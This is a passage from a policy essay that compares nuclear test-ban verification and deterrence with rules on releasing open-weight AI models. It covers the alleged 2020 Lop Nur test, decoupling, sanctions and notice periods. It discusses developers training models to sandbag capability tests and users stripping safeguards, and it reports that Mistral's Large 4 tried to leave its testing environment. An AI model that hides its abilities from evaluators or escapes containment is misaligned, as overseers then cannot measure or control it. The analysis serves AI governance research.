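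The 500-tonne figure is for the network as a whole, which can detect smaller explosions in some places. Seismologists who have recordings of past explosions at a site can search for faint signals of the same shape. According to a 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this might reveal tests of a few tons or less at known sites. But routine monitoring misses many events that small. Kitov estimates from more than 5,000 events in and around western China that the official bulletin is complete there only above about magnitude 4.

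A tester could exploit this by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. In an ordinary underground test, the device is in close contact with the rock, which carries away much of the shock wave. In a cavity, the pressure spreads out before it reaches the walls, so less of the energy becomes seismic waves. Both superpowers tried it. A 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang summarises, put the largest recorded reduction in the seismic signal at a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and gave an expected factor of only 20 to 40 for harder rock.

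Hiding a one-kiloton test this way would require a cavity about 20 metres in radius, according to Kitov. A sphere works best, and long, tunnel-like cavities muffled chemical explosions by factors of only about 5 to 10. Hard rock may also crack and let radioactive gas escape, which could reveal a test that seismic stations missed. Thick salt seals in the debris better, but not every test site has it. The National Academies also noted that a tester could not be sure in advance how much the cavity would muffle the explosion.

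What a state could learn from a hidden test depends on the yield. According to the same report, tests below 100 tons would help with warhead safety and simple low-yield bombs, and tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could improve or validate some more advanced designs. A monitoring network that misses only very small tests therefore still prevents much of the learning a weapons programme would want from testing.

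### The events near Lop Nur in June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and used decoupling to hide it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he also said China had been preparing for tests of "hundreds of tons". The US had raised concerns about Lop Nur in its compliance reports since 2019, but Liang calls DiNanno's statement the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations under the CTBT.

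China called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing, which President Trump had said it would do. On the day of DiNanno's speech, Floyd said the IMS had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test.

On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave more details. He said a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75, and that the data did not fit a mining blast or an earthquake, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. In a second statement the same day, the CTBTO said the IMS had detected two very small events, 12 seconds apart, but they were far below the 500-tonne level and the data could not establish their cause with confidence.

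Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO mentioned these events only in its second statement. The two statements are compatible, though, since in the first the CTBTO denied only that any event had the characteristics of a nuclear test. The CTBTO's coordinates put the two events roughly 60 kilometres apart and, by Osugi's estimate, well over 100 kilometres from the test site. If the positions were accurate, they would be evidence against a single explosion at Lop Nur. But NORSAR, a Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, said that only the station in Kazakhstan had detected the events, so nobody could determine exactly where they happened.

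NORSAR found some support for the American claim. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as they would be after an explosion. But Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, said in NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) that a natural event was still possible, because the signal was weak and came from one station. Pairs of small shocks can come from an explosion and the collapse of its cavity, but Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that earthquakes also produce them.

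It is possible to estimate how large the explosion would have been, if it was one. Seismologists commonly use the following relation for explosions in hard rock, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A magnitude of 2.75 gives log₁₀ *Y* = −1.70 / 0.75, or about −2.27, so the yield is roughly 0.005 kilotons, or 5 tonnes. This assumes an ordinary test, with the explosive in close contact with the rock. For a decoupled test, the yield is this figure multiplied by the decoupling factor. Osugi reports that NORSAR estimated 3 to 15 tonnes.

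| Setting | Decoupling factor | Yield from the relation | Yield from NORSAR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close contact with rock | 1 | 5 tonnes | 3–15 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 tonnes | 60–600 tonnes |
| Cavity in salt | 70 | 380 tonnes | 210–1,050 tonnes |

These figures are rough. The relation between magnitude and yield comes from much larger tests, mostly in eastern Kazakhstan, and may not hold for an explosion of a few tonnes at Lop Nur. An error of only 0.3 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5. The type of rock affects the estimate even more. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, but Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite or other rock. If the alleged test used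 the old tunnels, the middle row of the table is probably the best guide. All these estimates assume that the event was an explosion, and they don't rule out a small earthquake.

Satellite images were inconclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that a test might have left no visible trace, or taken place in another part of the site. They also found a magnitude 4.1 event about 200 kilometres away on the day in question, but thought it was probably unrelated to the site.

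Kitov searched the IMS data again with a more sensitive method, which looks for signals that resemble those of known events in the region. Over three days around the alleged test, he found 30 possible events, 12 of them on 22 June. The official bulletin listed only one for the area, apparently the same magnitude 4.1 event, which Kitov considers too strong to mistake for a secret test. Most of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggests mining and other industrial work. No analyst has reviewed them, and Kitov does not identify any as a nuclear test. But his results show how much activity routine monitoring can miss.

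Analysts disagree. The German institute SWP (2026) accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but thinks Germany should seriously consider the possibility that China broke the norm, partly because Beijing has not offered a convincing alternative explanation. US intelligence agencies believe that China carried out a series of very small tests, according to a Washington Post report cited by UNITED24 Media. The Polish institute PISM is more cautious. Its paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes that the CIA at first mistook an earthquake for a Russian test in 1997, and that a large conventional explosion or a permitted experiment could also explain the 2020 signal. The public evidence shows that a nuclear test is possible but does not prove one, though the United States may have better evidence than it has published.

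The United States is now trying to improve detection. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its Nevada test site, in an experiment aimed mainly at recognising decoupled explosions. According to NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for American nuclear warheads, researchers recorded ground motion, infrasound and electromagnetic signals, and sampled for tracers released with the blast. The data should help them refine their models of such explosions. It may be of little use for June 2020, because the public record of that event is only a faint signal from one station.

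### The disputed meaning of zero yield

Better sensors would not settle the disagreement about what the CTBT forbids. Liang writes that everyone who negotiated the treaty understood it to require zero yield. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test, and that it is technically difficult to draw a line between plutonium's natural fission and a self-sustaining chain reaction. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, told NPR that China and Russia may think the treaty permits small chain reactions. If so, China could consider an experiment permitted even though the United States considers it a breach. China has not used this defence, because it denies having tested at all.

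In the permitted experiments, American scientists use chemical explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium in tunnels at the Nevada site. A slightly larger experiment could breach the ban without producing a seismic signal detectable from far away. The United States ran such experiments during the 1958 to 1961 moratorium. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money, it had discovered that an accident might set off one of its warhead designs, and President Eisenhower approved small underground tests near Los Alamos, some of which produced a nuclear yield. The Soviets found out and objected.

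A laboratory can also exceed a treaty's limit by mistake. In 1957 an American safety test called Coulomb-C unexpectedly released the energy of 500 tons of TNT and forced the evacuation of part of the Nevada site. Rodgers and Bermudez mention it because a Chinese safety experiment might have gone wrong in the same way. If so, other governments could not tell whether the experiment had broken the treaty, even from an honest Chinese account of what the scientists intended.

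They suggest that the five older nuclear powers agree on a definition and visit one another's test sites. If the United States insists on testing, they would consider allowing tests below perhaps 500 tons under open monitoring. This would move the legal limit close to what the IMS can detect, so disputes like the one over Lop Nur would matter less. It would also legalise tests that the National Academies thought useful for improving weapons. Zero yield is hard to verify, but any higher limit would permit some of the development that the treaty is meant to prevent.

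### Judging a published model

An open-weight release is rather like a nuclear test carried out in public, where governments argue only about the yield. This comparison is a reconstruction, but it helps explain why so little of the experience with seismic monitoring applies to AI.

Seismologists can estimate an explosion's yield from the strength of its seismic waves, and the CTBTO can say that it would probably have detected an explosion of more than 500 tonnes. There is no comparable physical measure of an AI model's dangerous abilities, and test results vary with the testers' effort. Testers have no agreed threshold above which they would probably have detected such an ability.

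A developer could also hide an ability deliberately, by training a model to do badly on well-known tests while leaving the underlying skill easy for others to restore. This would be the nearest equivalent to decoupling, because the ability would be present but the test would record only a weak sign of it. A developer that stood to gain from publishing the model would have a motive to do this if a threshold would otherwise prevent publication. It could also stop testing once it had a reassuring result, and outsiders would find it much harder to prove that this was a breach.

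The yield of a nuclear test is fixed once the explosion is over, but an open-weight model can be modified after release, which makes the threshold harder still to apply. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions without safeguards, but removing safeguards mostly exposes what a model could already do. Users can also give a model new abilities by training it on specialist material or connecting it to better software tools. A model below the threshold at release might therefore exceed it a year later, even if its developer does nothing more.

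A rule could deal with this by applying the threshold to a worst-case version of the model, retrained for harm. OpenAI tested such versions of gpt-oss before publishing the weights. In July 2025 it delayed the release for more safety tests. Its researchers then retrained the model, as a malicious user with considerable resources might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They compared the results with other open and closed models.

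OpenAI reported that even the retrained versions did worse than o3, one of its closed models, which it had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It also found little biological capability beyond that of existing open-weight models, and took these results as a reason to go ahead with the release. Users have since made hundreds of versions without safeguards, according to Özcan and colleagues. OpenAI had expected this, so these versions do not show that its estimate was wrong.

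The study is a better guide to the risk than a test of the model with its safeguards intact, and OpenAI probably had more expertise and computing power than most attackers would. But OpenAI decided what to test, ran the tests and judged the results, with money and reputation at stake. It also tested only the methods it had at the time. Özcan and colleagues object that its standard was "a moving target" because it depended on the company's own framework and on which other models were available. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable evaluations. Even if everyone accepted OpenAI's result, it would not show whether those releases exceeded the same threshold.

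The files of a published model remain available for any qualified team to test again, whereas debris from a nuclear test decays and its seismic signal cannot be recorded a second time. Outsiders could therefore settle a dispute about a past release far more easily than they can settle what happened near Lop Nur, but only after the model had spread. Checking a model before publication requires the developer's cooperation, so it resembles an on-site inspection more than seismic monitoring.

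Leaks also make it hard to tell whether a developer has broken the rule. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had put them on a public file-sharing network. Everyone could see that the weights were out, but Meta had not published them. If a rule forbade only deliberate publication, a developer might let its weights leak on purpose and blame a thief. If the rule also required developers to protect their weights, investigators would have to examine the company's security, which outsiders can't see. A private transfer to a customer or a government puts the model in fewer hands at first, but anyone who receives the weights can publish them later.

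Governments could make breaches easier to identify by changing what counts as one. They could forbid developers to publish any model above a certain size until an independent body had tested and approved it. Anyone could then see whether a published model had approval, just as anyone can see that it is available to download. Disagreements would be about the tests, and the same body would settle them for every developer before release. However, harmless models would also have to wait for approval, and some dangerous models might be small enough to be exempt.

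### Evidence that would settle the question

A clear recording from a second station would help resolve the dispute over Lop Nur, as would the intelligence Washington has kept secret. Inspectors with access to the tunnels could look for radioactive debris. PISM (2026) doubts that anyone can resolve the dispute objectively without an inspection, and thinks the years since 2020 have made doing so harder. Even with good evidence of a tiny chain reaction, governments would need to agree that the treaty forbids it.

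For AI, much of the necessary evidence could come from models that are already public. Several teams could independently test the same weights against the same threshold. If they disagreed about which models exceeded it, the threshold would be too vague to enforce. Researchers could also compare a developer's worst-case estimate of a model's abilities with what users got the model to do over the following year or two. If users rarely exceeded the estimates, a regulator could set the limit with a known margin for error. If users regularly exceeded them by a wide margin, a ban based on ability would miss dangerous models, and governments would have to choose between a much lower threshold and a simpler rule that also blocked safe models.

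## Does anything that follows detection deter the act?

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Diplomats were then arguing about how many seismic stations and inspections a nuclear test ban would need, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen after a violation was detected. He argued that a government that expects to be caught may still break the ban if it thinks it can discourage, dodge or absorb the response. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, points out that Iklé was writing almost entirely about the proposed test ban. The later history of nuclear testing is therefore a fair check on his argument.

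*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND memorandum, divides the possible consequences of a breach into four kinds. World opinion might turn against the violator. The injured country might respond politically. It might take military steps to restore the position it would have been in without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off than before.

Iklé doubted that world opinion would deter violators, because people forget quickly. He expected sanctions to worry cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and to fade once the injured country decided that it had more important business with the violator. The injured country could also restore the old position, which under a test ban means testing again. He thought this was a weak deterrent, because a violator that escapes notice gains an advantage and one that is caught ends up about where it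 would have been without an agreement.

That left measures that go beyond restoration, which Iklé thought would deter better. But a country that takes them has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, which he called a "double sacrifice". According to Roberts, Iklé doubted that governments would manage it.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

The first moratorium relied on the kind of threat that Iklé considered weak. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing by early November 1958, as negotiations opened in Geneva. Both sides still had reasons to test. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958) said that officials in the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission wanted to develop smaller and cleaner weapons, and that the Soviets were reportedly some distance behind the West in the range of weapons they could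 build. No treaty bound the three governments, and the only sanction, according to The Spectator (1962), was the readiness of each to resume testing if another did.

The arrangement weakened before it collapsed. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had never joined, carried out its first test in February 1960. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did on 1 September.

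TIME later wrote that the Kremlin "broke" the moratorium after preparing in secret. "Broke" is a little strong, since Eisenhower had already withdrawn the American commitment, but the secret preparation mattered a great deal. The Soviet Union carried out 59 tests before the end of the year. One of them, on 30 October, released about 50 megatons and is still the largest man-made explosion. The United States responded with an underground test on 15 September but did not begin a new atmospheric series until April 1962.

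Soviet leaders must have expected the Americans to resume testing, but they went ahead anyway. By the time American testing reached a significant scale, the Soviets had finished much of the testing they wanted to do. World opinion had little effect either. Leaders of the non-aligned countries opened a conference in Belgrade on the day the Soviets resumed testing, and their criticism was mild. In 1962 the nuclear powers carried out 178 tests, still the record for a single year.

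### The Soviet halt of 1985–87

Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that it needed tests to modernise its weapons and keep them reliable, and that the Soviets had hurried through a series of their own beforehand. Gorbachev extended the halt several times. In 1986 the United States tested 14 times and the Soviet Union not at all. The Soviets resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and carried out 23 tests that year.

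A threat to resume testing works only on a government that wants the other side to keep refraining from tests. Washington evidently cared more about continuing its own. The episode also counts against the graduated reciprocation McNamara recommends, since Moscow waited more than eighteen months for a matching concession and did not get one.

The halt did bring some progress on monitoring. In 1986 the Soviets let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the Semipalatinsk test site, which suggested that Moscow might accept closer monitoring in future. But it took a change in what both governments wanted from testing, as well as fear of the response to a test, before they both stopped in the 1990s.

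### Sanctions on India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan knew in advance what the United States would do if they tested. A 1994 American law required the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit to any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that set off a nuclear explosion. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions on 13 May. He then tried to dissuade Pakistan with repeated telephone calls and offers of aid. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May and came under the same sanctions.

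The United States began to ease the sanctions within two months. In July Congress exempted credit for farm exports, which American wheat growers needed for their sales to Pakistan. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other measures for a year, and Clinton began issuing waivers in November. President Bush lifted the rest on 22 September 2001, when he wanted Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan. Seven years later the United States persuaded the other main suppliers of nuclear technology to open civil nuclear trade with India.

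This is very close to what Iklé had predicted. The United States cared about the tests but came to care more about other things it wanted from the same two governments. Roberts adds a problem that Iklé, writing mainly about two superpowers, had less reason to consider. When an agreement has many members, a breach often threatens only a few of them, and the rest have little reason to help enforce the agreement. Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in making North Korea comply with its nuclear obligations, and East Asian governments were similarly uninterested in Iraq's compliance.

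The sanctions on India and Pakistan after their 1998 nuclear tests may have helped deter further tests. Pakistan's economy was weak, and neither country has tested again. But each country completed its series within three days, before the sanctions could affect it. Both then declared moratoria, but they gave up less by doing so than they would have a month earlier, because they had already tested.

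### Sanctions on North Korea

North Korea gave other countries much more time to respond. Its six tests were spread over almost eleven years, and the UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each one.

| Test | Resolution | Delay | Main new restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 days | Heavy weapons, luxury goods |
| 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 days | All arms exports |
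| 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 days | Banking and transfers of cash |
| 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 days | Coal and iron exports, with exceptions |
| 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 days | A firm cap on coal exports |
| 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 days | Textile exports, refined oil imports |

The UN Security Council did not seriously restrict North Korea's main exports until after the country's fourth test. By then North Korea had learned much of what it needed. Its first explosion released less than a kiloton, and its sixth released well over 100. China, which accounted for most of North Korea's trade, wanted to prevent its neighbour's collapse as well as discourage testing.

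The US National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2021) has a checklist for studying breaches that includes whether the violator and the enforcers had unequal stakes in the outcome. The stakes were plainly unequal in this case, because North Korea's leaders regarded nuclear weapons as essential to their survival and no member of the Security Council had as much to lose.

North Korea has not tested a nuclear weapon since 2017. When Kim Jong Un announced a halt in April 2018, he said that the work was complete and further tests were unnecessary. His explanation isn't conclusive, because the harshest sanctions had been in force for several months and he was unlikely to admit that they had forced him to stop. There is better evidence that pressure helped earlier, before North Korea's first nuclear test. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator in the nuclear crisis of the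 early 1990s, thought sanctions had played an important part in winning concessions from North Korea.

### The threats to resume since October 2025

On 29 October 2025, US time, President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, notes that President Putin had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo. Neither involved a nuclear explosion, and it was unclear whether Trump wanted one. Within days his energy secretary said the tests would not include nuclear explosions.

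Putin nevertheless told his military to prepare options for resuming nuclear tests. His spokesman said Russia would keep to its moratorium unless the United States tested, in which case it would also test to maintain parity. China said it was keeping its own moratorium and urged the United States to do the same. Russia had already matched American policy in November 2023, when it withdrew its ratification of the CTBT because the United States had never ratified the treaty.

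Russia repeated its promise in November 2026, a year after Trump's post. Mikhail Ulyanov, its representative to the international organisations in Vienna, told Kommersant that Russia would respond if the United States or any other country tested. He spoke of "appropriate and proportionate" countermeasures, according to Comănescu, and thought it too optimistic to completely rule out a return to testing.

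No government appears to have tested a nuclear weapon since Trump's post. Ulyanov was still discussing a resumption of testing as a possibility, and the American explosion in Nevada in September 2026 was chemical.

Russia's promise is probably a stronger deterrent than the threat behind the 1958 moratorium. Rusten argues that the United States and Russia would lose most from a return to testing, because they have more data from past tests than anyone else and good alternatives to further testing. China would gain more than either, since it has tested far less. An American test would give Russia a reason to resume and China an opportunity to catch up. The United States has reason to avoid both outcomes, but one year without a test is weak evidence that fear of them held it back, since it may have had no need to test.

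A promise to answer any test also creates the risk that a government will answer one that never happened. Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" implied that other countries were already testing, and his officials later accused China of conducting a secret test in 2020, which outside experts could not confirm. Iklé had written that evidence of a breach must seem authoritative and impartial to the public. Roberts thinks the United States damaged its credibility in the 1980s when it failed to convince its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. He also suspects that allies sometimes dispute the evidence because accepting it would oblige them to act.

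### When the threat of a reply is enough

These cases differ in several respects at once, and a simple model helps to separate those differences. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) describes two ways inspections can deter, by making detection more likely and by reducing what a breach is worth to the evader. The model below is a reconstruction that starts from this framework and also counts what the violator loses when others abandon their own restraint.

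Suppose that an actor would gain *g* from the forbidden act, and that others would catch it with probability *p*. If they did, they would impose a penalty *S* and stop restraining themselves. The actor would then lose *V*, the value to it of their restraint, in every later period. It cares less about the distant future than the near future, so it multiplies the value of each further period by *d*, a number between 0 and 1. The loss is *dV* in the next period, *d*²*V* in the one after, and so on. These add up to *dV*/(1 − *d*), and the actor abstains if

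*p* (*S* + *dV*/(1 − *d*)) ≥ *g*

The numbers in the following table are invented only to show how the model behaves. In every row, the gain from acting is 10 and the only penalty is the loss of others' restraint.

| Situation | *V* | *p* | *d* | Expected loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others' restraint is worth a lot | 3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10.8 | Yes |
| Others' restraint is worth little | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.8 | No |
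| Worth little, but detection is certain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | No |
| Worth a lot, but the actor is impatient | 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | No |

The actor in the second row would abstain only if the penalty were at least about 9.1. The third row supports Iklé's main point, since perfect detection raises the expected loss only from 1.8 to 2.0. Better sensors don't deter an actor that doesn't mind the consequences of being seen. The last row shows that even valuable restraint does not deter an actor that cares mainly about the present.

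The model fits the nuclear cases fairly well. In 1961 the Soviet Union was behind, so it had a lot to gain. In 1986 the United States put little value on Soviet restraint. North Korea had almost nothing to lose if other countries ended their moratoria, so any deterrent had to come from penalties, which were mild for years. The United States in 2025 is closest to the first row. But nobody can measure these quantities, and it is easy to choose values afterwards that explain what happened. The model also assumes that a government calculates as one person would and expects the penalty to last. India had good reason to doubt in 1998 that it would.

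### Why a release is harder to deter

A state that wants an advanced weapon usually needs several tests, so other countries can respond before it has most of what it wants. Suppose the gain of 10 in the invented numbers comes from five tests worth 2 each, and a response after the first would cancel the value of the other four. The state then weighs a gain of only 2 against the expected loss. Even with *V* at 0.5, the penalty needed to deter it falls from about 9.1 to about 0.2.

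This advantage depends on a quick and effective reply. North Korea faced no such reply for years. The Soviet Union avoided one in 1961 by secretly preparing a long series of tests and then carrying it out quickly.

An open-weight release is more like the Soviet series than a single test. The developer does all the work beforehand and publishes the result in one step. By the time a government has decided how to respond, the files are on thousands of machines. Some of the developer's gain comes later, as companies adopt the model and pay for support, and governments could reduce that gain by forbidding companies to use a model released in breach of the rules. But criminals would ignore such a ban, so it would punish the developer without making anyone much safer.

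Responding with another release also makes little sense. If a competitor published a model of similar ability, the first developer would lose some business, but the public would already have the dangerous ability, and the second release would make it even easier to get. If the competitor published a stronger model, it would do new harm to everyone, including people in its own country. A threat to do so would be hard to believe, and carrying it out would be worse than not responding. Answering a nuclear test with another test is also harmful, but it at least restores some of the military balance that the first test upset.

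Developers also have less to lose than nuclear powers if the restraint ends. A company that sells hosted access benefits from competitors' restraint because it loses customers to free models, but it has little wish to publish its own best model anyway. A company that depends on open releases for attention and customers gets much less from an agreement that forbids them. And because a leading model falls behind within months, a developer may care little about what its competitors publish in two years. Both *V* and *d* are therefore probably low for the developers most likely to release.

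Deterrence would then rest mainly on *S*, which might be a fine, prosecution, or the loss of access to chips and markets. Governments have far more power over companies than over one another, which is the best reason to think penalties could deter releases better than they have deterred tests. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a dangerous model could do many times that much harm. A failing company might gamble on a release that a healthy one would avoid. A government might also hesitate to ruin a successful national company, for much the same reason that the United States gave up on punishing India.

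A late response also could not repair the damage, as it sometimes can in arms control. One of the four cases in NIPP's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* is a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, which the Soviet Union built in breach of a 1972 treaty on missile defence. American intelligence found it in 1983. In 1989, after six years of pressure, the Soviets admitted the breach and agreed to take the radar down. The pressure worked because a radar can be dismantled, but the same pressure on a developer could not take back a model it had already published.

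Penalties can deter irreversible acts, as the prospect of prison prevents some murders. But each failure is permanent, so failures accumulate. Suppose ten developers could each publish a dangerous model, and penalties give each a 95 per cent chance of not publishing in any one year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none publishes is 60 per cent over one year and only 8 per cent over five. A penalty that looks highly effective against a single company would probably fail to keep such a model private for long, though it might give defenders some time.

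### Stopping an act before it happens

Pressure over nuclear tests has worked best when applied before the explosion. In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet government told the United States, several governments pressed South Africa, and the test did not take place. In December 1995 American satellites recorded activity at India's Pokhran site, and the United States urged the Indian government not to test. India held no test that winter, although accounts differ on how much the American pressure mattered.

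A tester can learn from such a failure. In 1998 Indian engineers worked mostly at night and hid their equipment from satellites, and American intelligence missed the preparations. Activity at a test site can also be innocent. According to Rusten, CNN reported in 2023 that satellite images showed new tunnels, roads and storage buildings at Russian, Chinese and American sites. All three countries run permitted experiments at these sites and maintain programmes that would let them resume testing, so nobody could tell from the images what any of them intended.

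American officials have estimated that preparing even a basic nuclear test in Nevada would take at least six months, and a fully instrumented one two or three years. A developer with a finished model only has to upload it. Outsiders might notice that a company was training a large model, but training looks the same whether or not the company plans to publish the weights.

A rule on releases would therefore have to create the warning that a test site provides naturally. One way is a notice period, in which the developer announces a planned release and lets outsiders test the model first. Mistral's release of Large 4 in October 2026 is an example, although the company arranged the notice period voluntarily and had commercial reasons for it.

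On 6 October Mistral made a preview of Large 4 available on its own servers and said it would publish the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). The company planned to spend the three weeks testing the model with developers, cybersecurity companies and government agencies, who would receive a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, named after the model's nickname, reported that the weights would follow once security tests were complete.

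Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* reports that Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. Mistral can give that assurance only while the model is on its own machines.

Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The company had kept training the model after the preview, and says that three more weeks of training raised its score from 28 to 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model carries out programming tasks on its own. Anyone who examined only the 6 October version would have seen a noticeably weaker model than the one published. Mistral may have given its partners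 newer versions, but a notice period works only if somebody tests the weights that the developer will publish.

Mistral also reports that the final model refused 97 per cent of malicious cyber requests, up from 95 per cent for the preview. Those rates are little guide to the worst case, in which somebody has removed the refusals. Security companies and governments may have learned more about that case from the less restricted version Mistral gave them, but their access did not necessarily include permission to retrain the model to do harm.

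In some ways, outsiders can learn more from a preview than from a satellite image. Nobody can judge a warhead's design from a photograph of a tunnel, while a tester with access to a model can try it on hundreds of dangerous tasks. But a preview depends on the developer's cooperation. Satellites can photograph a test site without permission, so a government that wants to keep a test secret has to work hard to hide the preparations. Mistral could have published Large 4 without warning, and nobody outside the company would have had a chance to object.

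Rusten proposes something closer to a preview for nuclear sites. The five older nuclear powers would agree to let independent scientists or the CTBTO help monitor their permitted experiments, probably with standard neutron detectors that could show whether an experiment had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each government would give up some secrecy so that others would not have to guess. A developer that let outsiders retrain its model before publication would make a similar exchange. It would have to trust them with the weights or let them retrain the model on its own servers.

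A compulsory notice period would need more than Mistral's voluntary one. The developer would have to stop changing the model, or have the testing repeated after any substantial change. Testers would need enough access to estimate how dangerous users could make it. Most importantly, somebody would need the authority to delay or forbid publication if the results were bad. Without that authority, governments would get early warning of a dangerous release and could fix some of the flaws the model might exploit, but the developer could still publish on schedule.

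With such authority, a government would not have to rely on punishment. Before publication, the developer still wants approval that the government can withhold, and loses money and attention with every week of delay. In the model's terms, the government would be reducing *g* before the act, when even a modest reduction may be enough, instead of trying to impose a very large *S* afterward. If a developer published without approval, the breach would be immediately obvious, and the government could act without waiting for a disaster.

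None of this would stop a developer determined to publish and willing to skip the notice period. Unless governments also controlled an earlier step, such as access to training chips, the only obstacle would be fear of penalties, which has the weaknesses already described. The notice period would help most when a developer had misjudged its model and would withhold it if testers showed it was dangerous.

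## Do the actors still need the act?

Deterrence is easier when the actor has little to gain from the forbidden act. A sceptic could argue that states accepted the test bans because they could replace the forbidden tests or no longer needed them. If so, a ban on open-weight releases might have to wait until developers could do without releasing weights.

### From the atmosphere to underground

The PTBT fits this explanation well because it left the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain free to test underground. The table shows what the two largest programmes did around that time.

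| Year | US, air or water | US, underground | Soviet, air or water | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 27 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| 1958 | 62 | 15 | 34 | 0 |
| 1959–60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

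The United States was ready to move its testing underground. By the end of 1962 it had carried out 89 underground tests, and the Soviet Union only two. The Soviets had more to learn about testing underground, which may be one reason their programme recovered slowly. They had also just finished an exceptionally large series of tests.

The 1963 treaty did not reduce the number of tests. The United States tested 268 times from 1953 to 1962 and 389 times from 1964 to 1973. The Soviet total fell from 218 to 174, but 138 of the earlier tests took place in 1961 and 1962. Together the two countries tested about 16 per cent more in the later decade, partly because the earlier one included the moratorium. Across all countries, 1,456 of the 2,056 known tests took place after 1963, according to the yearly figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

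The treaty did reduce fallout. The three original parties never tested in the atmosphere again, and France and China, which had not joined, conducted all 69 atmospheric tests since 1963. Japan's Ministry of the Environment reports that the average yearly radiation dose from tritium, one of the radioactive products of testing, peaked at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and had fallen to 0.01 by 1999. According to the United Nations, however, underground explosions can also release a lot of radioactive debris if they vent to the surface.

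Self-interest doesn't explain all of this. The Americans were already moving their tests underground, but the Soviets carried out 78 of their 79 tests in 1962 in the atmosphere or under water. They probably would not have given up such tests so abruptly without an agreement. The treaty limited the Soviets to underground testing, which put them at some disadvantage, but they could still get most of what they wanted.

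### The halt of the 1990s

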